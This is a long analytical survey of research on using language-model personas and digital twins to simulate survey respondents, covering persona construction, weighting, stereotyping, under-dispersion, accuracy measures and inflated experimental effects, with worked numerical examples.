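| Use new cases unlike any in the training data | Value fails or becomes erratic | Value persists if the character still applies | Value persists |
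| Raise the cost, or remove signs of a test | Depends on what such texts usually contain | Depends on what post-training rewarded | Value weakens gradually, if at all |

The evidence so far fits the first two readings, imitation and a trained character, better than the third, a stable disposition. Imitation would explain why models matched people's ratings of moral scenarios until Schröder and colleagues changed a few important words. A trained character better explains biases that appear only after post-training, such as the bias towards answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. It would also explain why four lines about a tractor could make Gemini act as a driver following rules instead of a moral agent. A stable disposition to protect animals should not have vanished when the researchers deleted a mention of morality, though perhaps it would reappear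 if the models believed the animals were real.

People's conduct also depends heavily on the situation. In the VALACT-15K data, people's declared and enacted values matched barely better than the models' did. We can call a person kind even if they are sometimes unkind under pressure, so it would be unreasonable to require perfect consistency before saying that a model has a disposition. A better standard would be whether knowing a model's behaviour in one setting helps predict its behaviour in another, beyond what we would predict for any model. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the farm and in the travel test are discouraging, but results from one model don't support a general conclusion.

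Sarah Hubbard, in a media release from Harvard's Ash Center, warns the public and policymakers against treating these systems as "genuine ethical-moral agents". The release proposes certifying models for specific competencies instead of giving them one overall score. This would suit the evidence better, but the certificates would have to cover the harness and its instructions as well as the model. If Claude Sonnet 5 had been certified without the four lines about the tractor, the certificate would have been wrong by a factor of six once someone added them.

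## Building a population of simulated people

To predict what a public would choose, researchers need many simulated respondents and must decide which kinds of people to include and how many of each.

The usual method is silicon sampling, from *Out of One, Many*, which Argyle and colleagues published in a journal in 2023. They argued that GPT-3 has many political biases rather than one, and that a backstory in the prompt can select among them. With one persona for each person in a real survey, the estimate for the whole public is

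share in favour = Σ (group's share of the population × share of that group in favour)

Some groups write far more of the internet than others, so a model's training data poorly reflect each group's share of the population. Researchers therefore take these shares from a survey or census and use the model only to estimate how each group would answer. Argyle and colleagues called a model's ability to reproduce the answers of different groups "algorithmic fidelity".

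### What goes into a persona

The simplest persona is a list of demographic labels, such as age, sex, education and party. Labels can represent average differences between groups, at least where people have written a lot about those differences, but not differences within a group. Two people with the same labels get the same prompt, so their simulated answers differ only through the randomness of the output, and Jang and colleagues showed that this randomness reproduces real disagreement poorly.

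To make personas less generic, researchers often have a model expand the labels into a life story. This needs no extra data, but a biography written from five labels contains no more evidence about real people than the labels do. It may make a persona's answers more consistent with each other, but its details show only what the model associates with the labels. *Position: Synthetic Persona Needs Explicit Grounding and Standardized Reporting* warns against treating vivid narratives as evidence of realism and asks researchers to state where a persona's information comes from, whom the persona represents and what claims it can support.

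Survey histories add information about individuals. In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe building digital twins of 2,058 Americans. Over four rounds, each person spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions, including personality scales, intelligence tests and economic games. The researchers set aside 88 of the questions, gave the model a prompt with all the others and the person's answers, and had it predict the answers to the 88. People answered those 88 again in the last round, which showed how consistent their own answers were. Accuracy varied by only about four percentage points across the models, formats and instructions the researchers tried.

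A survey history can represent how one person's traits and opinions fit together, but it can't easily make a model ignore what it has learned. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins answered correctly, compared with about 10% of the people. The twins' answers also showed far more trust in medicine. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that was risky but less deadly than the flu it prevented, compared with 4% of twins.

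Interviews let people bring up things no questionnaire asks about. A team led by Joon Sung Park used interview transcripts to build simulated twins of more than 1,000 people. According to Toubia and colleagues, these twins matched the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. However, interviews are expensive, and people leave things out when talking to an interviewer.

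The last option is to use texts a person has already produced, such as speeches or social media posts. This can work without the person's cooperation, so it suits people who rarely answer surveys. But public texts mostly show what people want the public to hear, and those who write little are left out of the simulated population.

### Virtual chief executives

Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, built moral personas for the heads of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies from interviews, news articles and annual reports. They used a text-analysis tool to score each executive on the five concerns of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgements on: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

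For 25 of the executives, Garzon-Vico and colleagues compared personas built from four sets of information: demographics alone, the texts alone, the moral scores with demographics, and the scores with the texts. Each persona filled in a standard moral questionnaire. When the prompt included scores and demographics, the personas' answers correlated with the scores at 0.60 to 0.67 for every concern except authority, where the correlation was 0.18. With the texts alone, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.35. The researchers conclude that psychological theory makes personas more faithful.

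This test was bound to favour the personas with the scores, because it checked their answers against numbers already in their prompts. The result shows that the model mostly followed its instructions. The personas with only texts may have disagreed with the scores because either the model or the scoring tool misread the executives.

The researchers then tested 181 virtual executives, using scores and demographics, on six dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and compared the results with those of 307 ordinary people from an earlier study. Among the ordinary people, those who cared more about harm or purity were less willing to sacrifice someone (correlations of −0.21 for harm and −0.16 for purity). When the virtual executives used all their scores together, both correlations were about zero. Garzon-Vico and colleagues say that the overall pattern survived in a weaker form, but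 correlations this close to zero don't show a pattern in either direction.

They also suggest that the weak aversion to harm reflects how executives think. That may be true, but no real executive answered the dilemmas, so the result could instead come from a failed simulation. Building personas from the moral scores of the 307 ordinary people would help test this. If the link between harm and sacrifice disappeared in those personas too, the cause would be the method.

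### Sampling and weighting

Even if every persona answers correctly, the total will be wrong if the mix of personas is wrong. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many people support giving younger patients priority for transplants. Half the population is under 50 and half lives in cities, but younger people mostly live in cities and older people mostly don't:

| Group | Share of population | Support |
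|---|---|---|
| Under 50, city | 40% | 80% |
| Under 50, countryside | 10% | 30% |
| 50 or over, city | 10% | 30% |
| 50 or over, countryside | 40% | 20% |

True support is

0.40 × 80% + 0.10 × 30% + 0.10 × 30% + 0.40 × 20% = 46%

A researcher who knows only that each trait splits 50/50 might draw age and home independently. Each of the four groups then makes up a quarter of the personas, and estimated support is 40%, which is six points too low even though the shares of young people and city residents are both correct.

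A model that invents its own personas might make the opposite mistake and produce only young people in cities and older people in the countryside. Both traits would still split 50/50, but the estimate would be 50%. As long as those splits are right,

error = (simulated share − true share of young city residents) × (80 − 30 − 30 + 20)

which gives −0.15 × 40 = −6 points for the independent draw and 0.10 × 40 = +4 points for the stereotyped one. The sum in the second bracket measures how much the effect of one trait depends on the other. Here, living in a city raises support by 50 points among the young and by 10 among the old. If it raised support equally at both ages, the sum would be zero and drawing the traits independently would do no harm.

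Researchers can correct a wrong mix by weighting each persona:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the personas

After the independent draw, each of the two large groups gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 and each of the two small ones gets 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4, which brings the estimate back to 46%. Weighting cannot restore a group that has no personas.

Copying complete sets of traits from a representative survey, as Argyle and colleagues did, is safer because real records keep the combinations intact. But ten traits with three categories each produce 59,049 combinations, and an ordinary survey has too few respondents to include most of them. Pollsters handle this with statistical models that estimate opinion in small groups partly from larger, similar ones.

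Weighting also can't fix wrong answers. If the model gave young people in the countryside the same 80% support as those in cities, the estimate would be 51% even if the mix of simulated people matched the real population exactly.

### Invented lives and missing people

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when models supply more of each persona. They used six models to generate about a million personas of Americans. The simplest personas used traits sampled from census data. For others, the model filled in a template, and for the most detailed, it wrote a free-form biography. They then simulated presidential elections and opinion surveys with these personas.

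The more detail a model invented, the further left the simulated public moved, with one exception, which leaned right. In the most extreme case, the Democrats won every state. This is probably because post-trained models tend to write pleasant, public-spirited characters. If the biography of a 60-year-old man in rural Texas mentions that he volunteers at a nature reserve, the model will probably give him greener opinions than most of his neighbours have. His age, sex and home still match the census, so checking the demographic labels would not reveal the problem. Researchers could catch some of this drift by having people read a sample of the biographies and guess each character's party, then comparing the guesses with real figures. Li and colleagues' results justify their call for a proper science of persona generation with shared standards.

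The way researchers collect data also excludes some groups. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first of four survey rounds for Toubia and colleagues, 18% did not complete all four, so the twins represent people willing to answer hours of questions. Garzon-Vico and colleagues could include only executives who had stayed in office long enough to leave sufficient text.

### Party stereotypes and unusual people

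Personas with accurate labels can still give stereotyped answers. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave a range of models the traits of more than 17,000 real Americans and asked for each person's view on 30 policies. The models relied heavily on party. When the researchers placed everyone on a single left-right scale, 26 of 27 models put Democrats and Republicans further apart than they really are.

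A national total can hide exaggerated differences between parties. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average error was 10 percentage points for the whole sample, but 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. The error for the whole sample is smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. They would cancel much less if a researcher used the same personas to study a mostly Republican state.

Persona details can create polarisation in simulations of social networks too. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, once the researchers removed some details from the personas, simulated users began to form ties with users from the opposing party and engaged more with content that was less polarising.

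People with unusual combinations of traits are hard to simulate for a model that relies on party. GPT-3.5 Turbo got the majority position of white Republicans right on 83% of issues, but that of Black Republicans on only 50%. Shor and colleagues conclude that models can't simulate rare groups, which contradicts a common selling point of simulated respondents. But the model's average error was large for both groups, and slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points) than for white Republicans (29 points). Perhaps Black Republicans are more evenly divided on many issues, so that an error of the same size more often puts the majority on the wrong side. The sample also included only 121 Black Republicans.

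Shor and colleagues also found that the order of the facts in a persona affects estimates of policy support. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates ranged from 6 to 20 points, depending on the policy, and was at least 10 points for 13 of the 30 policies. Estimated support for cutting police spending varied from 36% to 52%, enough to turn a clear majority against into a majority in favour.

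These are the most extreme of 100 results. For most policies, the standard deviation across orders was about 2 points, so a typical reordering changes the result much less. Some of the variation may be randomness between runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model. Still, the range is wide enough that researchers should average over several random orders, as they should over wordings.

### Moral values outside the West

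*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) tested whether models can estimate the moral values of different countries. The details here come from *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026). The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated moral statements from one to five. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times per question how the average person in each country would respond. They ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

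The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate how much Westerners value care and authority, and underestimated how much people in most countries value equality and purity. The largest errors were for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

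A persona defined only by nationality would probably inherit these errors, since the model has to draw on the same associations. Prompting in the local language doesn't solve the problem. Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in languages such as Arabic and Urdu, and models prompted in those languages still underestimated non-Western values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgements varied with the language of the prompt but didn't reproduce the real differences between countries.

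Some of the gap may come from how people use rating scales. Respondents in some cultures tend to agree with any survey statement, which raises their scores whatever they value. The human samples were also recruited online and may overrepresent educated people with international connections. But the researchers found the same pattern with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) compared 20 models with two other international surveys and found that the models' moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.82 on average in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere.

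More detailed personas don't necessarily help. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Dodds and Danforth) compared model-generated personas with real people in Bangladesh. The personas did worse on culturally specific questions and scored much lower on empathy and credibility.

### Where personas work best

The best evidence for personas comes from questions that did not exist when the model was trained. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a test by Kozlowski and colleagues, who used a version of GPT-3 trained on texts up to October 2019. The model reproduced the differences between Republicans and Democrats on Covid-19 policy in 84% of cases. Its training data ended before the pandemic began, so it can't have memorised those survey results and must have extended what it had learned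 about the parties to a new subject.

This case is also favourable because American parties are among the most written-about groups in the world, and disputes over Covid rules resembled older ones about government power and personal freedom. The same method would probably do worse on a subject that divides people along unfamiliar lines, or for a group that appears in the training data mainly in outsiders' descriptions.

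Personas therefore make the most sense when the researcher copies them from real records, asks about well-documented groups, and wants to predict which groups will be more favourable rather than their exact level of support. They are also useful for spotting confusing survey questions and choosing which of ten versions of a policy to test in a human study.

### Speaking for a group

A persona of a Nigerian farmer may say "we need this policy", but no real Nigerian farmer has said so, even if the prediction is correct. People answering a survey can change their minds, reject the question or bring up something the researcher never considered, and a persona may not do any of this the way they would.

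*Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared people's comments about changing their health habits with those of personas that had similar backgrounds. Most of the people talked about retirement without being asked, but the personas did not, although their ages and illnesses implied that they had retired. Newer models may well infer this, but researchers can only check for omissions they already know about.

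Simulating named people can also misrepresent their views. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models produced plausible arguments that drew on facts from a politician's life but defended a position the politician had not taken. A reader who saw only the argument could easily believe the politician held that position.

Pollsters also make claims about people they never interviewed, especially when they use statistical models to estimate opinion in small groups, so defenders of simulation can fairly draw the comparison. But unlike those models, personas built only from labels don't start from recent answers by members of the public or come with tested margins of error.

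A better reply is that the alternative to a persona is often an official's guess. Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, points out that people misjudge other groups too, and that liberals and conservatives misjudge each other in predictable ways. If a model's guess is more accurate than the official's, it seems unreasonable to reject it because a machine produced it. Zewail argues, in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, that social scientists should not replace human participants with models. These positions are compatible, since a model's guess can be useful even if it can't replace asking people.

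Researchers can also ask a model to estimate how a population would answer, rather than have it answer in the first person. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the average answer, how much answers vary, or what share of people would choose each option. Asking for the variation and the shares captured the range of human answers better than common strategies did. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) similarly rejects the idea that many independent personas add up to a realistic distribution. This approach also makes it clear that the result is an estimate, as in "the model estimates that 46% would support this". Dillion and colleagues' models were poor at judging their own errors, so their estimates still need checking against people.

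This answers the objection when someone wants a forecast, but not when a government has promised to consult people, because consultation gives them a chance to influence the decision. A ministry that asks patients about a new transplant rule, for example, should want to hear about problems that nobody thought to put in the questionnaire. Whether people agreed to be simulated is a separate question.

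## Measuring the gap between simulated and human answers

Researchers test whether a simulated population resembles a real one by asking both the same questions and comparing the answers. They can compare averages, individuals, groups or the effects of an experiment. A simulation can do well on one of these comparisons and poorly on another.

### What each measure hides

Suppose five people rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that younger patients should have priority for kidneys, and they answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Here are three simulations of the same five people, in the same order:

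| Simulated answers | Error in the average | Accuracy | Correlation | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.80 | none | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2 points | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.60 | −1 | 1 |

The error in the average is the simulated mean minus the human mean. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation of the human answers, so that they can compare questions with different scales. Individual accuracy measures how close each simulated answer is to that person's own:

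accuracy = 1 − (average distance between simulated and human answers / length of the scale)

A scale from 1 to 7 has a length of 6, so an answer that is one point off scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who agree more than others have simulated counterparts who also agree more. The ratio of spreads is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means that simulated respondents differ from one another less than people do, which is called under-dispersion.

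Giving everyone a 3 produces the highest accuracy in the table, although it uses no information about any individual. The answers from 3 to 7 rank the five people perfectly, but they would lead an official to think the public favours the rule when it leans against it. The reversed answers would suit a pollster who needs only the totals but badly mislead anyone who wants to know who supports the rule.

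The subgroup error is the error in the average for a single group, such as people over 65. In an experiment, researchers show half the respondents a different version of a question and check whether the two halves differ as much in the simulation as they do among people. Psychologists usually express this difference as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two averages / standard deviation of the answers

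A simulation that puts everyone two points too high can still recover the effect exactly, because the same error affects both halves.

### How well digital twins predict their humans

The most thorough comparison so far used the digital twins that Toubia and colleagues built from more than 500 survey answers per person. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,784 of the people behind those twins for 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered the studies and the basic measures, so they could not pick the most favourable or unfavourable results afterwards. *Science Advances* has since published the work, and Scimex summarises it in *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

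GPT-4.1 answered each question as each participant. Peng and colleagues also gave it prompts with less information, and compared everything with random answers:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

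The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic personas is small enough to be chance, but the extra answers raised the correlation by about a third. (A prompt with no personal information still has a nonzero correlation because some participants saw different versions of a question.) On one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. For example, if two people's true answers are 2 and 4, the demographic personas might answer 3 for both while the twins answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is then one point off, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

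A correlation of 0.2 means that differences between twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people. But some of the shortfall comes from the data rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction program on the same personal data plus some participants' answers to each new question. Even with answers from 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins are therefore of some use to someone who wants to know which people are likeliest to favour a new proposal and hasn't yet asked anyone.

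The twins are much worse at estimating averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues compare this with the error from surveying about ten people, which is slightly generous to the twins. The average from n randomly chosen people is typically off by about 0.8/√n standard deviations, so a survey of five people would do about as well.

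Adding more simulated people doesn't fix this, because they all share the same model's bias. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Making a human survey ten times larger would cut its random error by about two thirds. Morris and colleagues work with Verasight, which sells human surveys, but we would expect the same result from any biased source.

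### Accuracy compared with what

An accuracy of 0.748 sounds respectable until one notices that random answers score 0.629. People are not perfectly consistent either. Test-retest reliability is how well people's answers agree with their own earlier answers, and researchers use it as a ceiling for prediction. When Toubia and colleagues repeated some of their questions, people matched their earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.817. The twins' score then looks very different depending on where the comparison starts:

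- from zero: 0.748 / 0.817 = 92%
- from random answers: (0.748 − 0.629) / (0.817 − 0.629) = 63%
- from the model with no personal information: (0.748 − 0.734) / (0.817 − 0.734) = 17%

The answers to the 500 questions closed 17% of the remaining gap. A company selling twins could truthfully advertise the 92%, but the 17% is more useful for deciding whether to pay people to answer that many questions.

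These percentages are rough because the ceiling came from different tasks. People repeated pricing questions and classic experiments on biases, while the 164 outcomes came from new studies that nobody repeated. The 63% would become 79% if people's consistency on the new questions were 0.78, and 52% if their consistency were 0.86.

Interviews produced better results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers have since rerun the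 simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4.1.

For the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues counted exact matches on 150 questions. Random answers matched 35% of the time, but giving everyone the most common answer matched 59.3%. Measuring from that baseline to people's own consistency gives the following:

| Method | Exact matches | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
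| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographic labels alone were almost useless for predicting individuals, which agrees with the Columbia results. But the combined personal data closed two thirds of the gap, which is strong evidence that language models can use detailed information about a person.

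Much of the useful information in the interviews was fairly plain fact. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries reduced it to 68.7%, so the way people talked mattered little. Although the researchers had removed survey questions that closely duplicated interview questions, the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions. They gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten, as when a participant is a student and so probably has no supervisor at work.

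People's own consistency isn't quite a ceiling. A retest compares two answers that both contain some randomness, while a perfect prediction of someone's stable opinion would contain none. Researchers can allow for this with a standard correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of people × reliability of simulation)

On questions with ordered answers, participants' retest correlation was 0.76, so a perfect prediction of their stable opinions would correlate at √0.76 = 0.87 with their answers on one day. The best simulation reached 0.64, or 0.74 after correcting for participants' inconsistency. That inconsistency therefore explains part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, and errors in the simulation explain the rest.

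### When people play for money

The personal data did not improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices were off by 0.27 with demographics alone and by 0.29 with interviews and surveys. No version of the prompt did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which would have been off by 0.28. People's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21.

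The simulated players' choices were also closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most money. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they call hyper-rationality. Their digital twins got nearly every question with a correct answer right, and tended to choose what a well-informed, calculating person would choose.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. In the terms used earlier, interviews contain declared values and the games measure enacted ones. This is a serious limitation for policy work because many policies rely on incentives. A twin might correctly report that someone cares about the environment but poorly predict whether that person would pay a higher fare to take the train.

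### Too little spread

In the Columbia study, the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was significant for 140 of them. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins remain too close to the underlying model.

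Some under-dispersion is what we should expect from a model that is trying to predict individuals. Let s be the standard deviation of the human answers, k the ratio of spreads and r the correlation. Then

average squared error = (error in the average)² + s²(1 + k² − 2kr)

The error is smallest when k equals r. With a correlation of 0.2 and no error in the average, a simulation with the full human spread has a squared error of 1.6s². One with a fifth of the human spread has 0.96s², and one that gives everybody the average has 1.0s². A forecaster who knows little about each person should therefore keep predictions close to the average. Treating those predictions as a sample of the public would understate how much people's answers differ.

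Suppose that opposition to a policy follows a bell curve, and that people protest if they are more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 6.7% of the population. In the study by Park and colleagues, the answers of demographic personas had 0.70 times the human spread. A simulation with that spread would put only 1.6% above the same threshold, so it would miss most of the protesters even if it got average opinion exactly right. With interviews and survey answers, the ratio rose to 0.87, which would give 4.2%.

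Adding random numbers to the answers can restore the spread but makes individual predictions worse, so a good ratio of spreads means little unless the correlation is also good. Personas based on a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves showed a similar problem. Their answers to different questions seemed more human because they were less tightly connected than those of the other simulated respondents, but they were also the least accurate. Park and colleagues attribute the looser connections to noise.

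Simulated people are also too consistent across questions. These are some of the distortions Park and colleagues measured:

| Measure | Demographic persona | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

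If half the public supports each of two policies, a correlation of 0.12 between them means that 28% support both, while a correlation of 0.36 means 34%. A simulation that overstates correlations in this way across many questions makes people's opinions on one issue seem more predictable from their opinions on others than they are. It will therefore underestimate how many people could join an unusual coalition, for example for lower taxes and stricter environmental rules.

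### Groups that look too different, or too alike

In the Pew Research Center experiment, errors were larger for Republicans and Black adults, so correcting the national total would not be enough. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, September 2026) also reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously. Pew conducts polls and believes that speaking to the public is essential, but its findings agree with those of researchers who have no financial interest in polling.

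Both problems could have the same cause. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If the model gives every persona its group's most likely answer, simulated support is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, so a 20-point difference becomes a 100-point one. If the groups are equally large, total support is still 50%, so the error doesn't show in the total. Real simulations are rarely this extreme, but Jang and colleagues showed that a model often gives the same answer almost every time.

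Verasight found the opposite in its forecast of the 2026 Senate elections, which estimated vote probabilities for 1,000 personas in each state. The differences between groups mostly went in the right direction but were too small. Using probabilities may explain the contrast with Pew, since a persona can be 60% likely to vote for a candidate instead of certain to. But the two tests differ in many other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of using probabilities.

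Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* cites an earlier test in which the company's synthetic samples came within four percentage points of real ones on common political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of that error must come from the human survey, since an estimate based on only 50 people from a group has a standard error of about 7 points. This can't account for a 30-point error, but it would make a 10-point error in a small group much weaker evidence against the synthetic samples.

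A simulation can also predict individuals less accurately in some groups than in others. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Those people may just be more consistent, which researchers should check before attributing the difference to the model. In the study by Park and colleagues, accuracy with interviews and surveys differed by 5.2 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups, but people's own consistency differed by the same amount. With demographics alone, the accuracy gap was 7.9 points. Inconsistency does little to explain the errors that Pew found, though, because random changes of mind largely cancel out in a group's average.

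### Predicting the results of experiments

Someone choosing between ten ways of explaining a transplant rule needs to know which will work best, and may not care whether the simulation overstates support for all ten. The best evidence for simulation comes from questions of this kind. In the test on 70 American experiments that Anthis and colleagues cite, GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in effects. Park and colleagues cite later work by the same team, published in *Nature* in 2026, as evidence that models can predict the results of interventions they haven't seen, but exaggerate those results.

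Their own five experiments showed both tendencies. One tested whether people judge a harm to be worse when it was intended, and another tested how unfairness affects emotions. When the prompt included interviews and surveys, the simulated effects correlated with the human ones at 0.92. With only five experiments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The short self-written personas did about as well, so the detailed personal data can't have produced the high correlation.

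The simulated effects were far too large. The typical effect was 4.9 times the human one with interviews and surveys, and 8.2 times with demographics. This matters to anyone using a simulation to plan a human study. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs roughly

people in each half = 16 / d²

If the real effect is 0.2, a study needs 400 people in each group to detect it. Researchers who relied on a simulation that inflated the effect to 0.98 would recruit only 17 per group, and their study would probably miss the effect.

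Under-dispersion explains some of this inflation, since dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger d. But if the model's standard deviation in the experiments was 0.87 times the human one, as it was in the survey, this would inflate effects by only 15%. Most of the inflation would then come from the model responding too strongly to the change itself, probably because the change is the most noticeable thing in a short prompt, whereas a tired participant may hardly notice it.

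Simulations can also produce effects that people don't show. One of the five experiments tested whether dehumanising others makes people more willing to harm them. Among the human participants, the effect was 0.04 and not significant. The demographic personas showed a significant effect of 0.23, and twins built from survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, −0.16. The twins that included interviews correctly showed no significant effect. Statistical significance means very little in a simulation, because a researcher can generate more respondents until almost any quirk of the model becomes significant.

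People may already be good at this kind of prediction. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of their experiments. Their predictions were compatible with the real effect on people in all five, but with the effect on twins in only two. This suggests that a simulation should outperform an informed guess before anyone relies on it. It doesn't show that the respondents would predict better than a good simulation, since predictions with a wide enough margin of error are compatible with almost any result.

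### Training a model on human answers

If post-training makes chatbots less human-like, further training on human behaviour might reverse the effect. The best-known attempt is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues found that such training can help even on new tasks.

Critics doubt that Centaur is a general simulation of people. When Schröder and colleagues reworded their moral scenarios, Centaur's answers changed hardly more than those of the ordinary Llama 3.1. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins performed worse when built on Centaur instead of GPT-4.1. They suggest that the cause might be the older Llama model underneath, the format of their questions, or the difference between their studies and the ones Centaur was trained on. The last would be the most worrying for anyone who wants to use Centaur on a new policy, but the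 experiment doesn't show which of the three is responsible.

Training a model on the exact questions it will be asked improves its accuracy. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then tested it on other participants. It matched 75.2% of their survey answers, compared with 69.0% before training. The same training with only demographic information reached 62.2%, so the model needed both the personal data and the training. In the economic games, however, the trained model lowered its average error to 0.24, below that of any prompted simulation, by giving nearly everyone the same answer and ignoring the differences between people.

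A simpler program based on decision trees reached 72.6% on the survey, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with all the personal data. Like the trained Qwen, it had to learn from other people's answers to the same questions. A ministry that has already asked a few hundred people about a proposal may not need a language model to predict how others would answer. The ministry could also use those answers to correct the simulation statistically. Claude's advantage is that it can answer questions nobody has been asked yet, but its errors on those questions are also the hardest to detect.

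### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. An earlier version of the interview study reported much higher correlations than the Columbia study, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them across questions for each person. Almost everyone agrees more with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy being ill", so a simulation can score highly this way without any information about the individual. In the latest version, demographic personas correlated at 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving every person the average score.

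The questions also differ. The General Social Survey has asked about many of the same attitudes for decades, and researchers have published many analyses of the answers. A model may have learned how religious, conservative or highly educated Americans tend to answer, even though it has never seen these participants' answers. Using that knowledge is fair when the goal is to predict answers about a long-standing issue. The Columbia studies covered a much wider range of topics, often with new material, so the model had less to draw on.

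Morris and colleagues found the same contrast within one set of twins. The twins' estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was within 2.1 points of a real poll, but their estimates for newer or less prominent questions were off by as much as 12.8 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help. The twins were most accurate on presidential approval, which pollsters measure so often that there is little need to simulate it.

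As with Milgram's study, a model's training data may also include the result of the experiment being simulated. The Columbia twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with whatever option is preselected, in a classic experiment from a 2003 paper on organ donation, but not in a new experiment on defaults. The obvious explanation is that the model reproduced the classic result from its training data. Other differences between the two experiments could also explain this, but the twins generally behaved as the published literature would predict when that prediction was clear. The five experiments that Park and colleagues used were also published, so the high correlation they found may partly reflect results in the model's training data.

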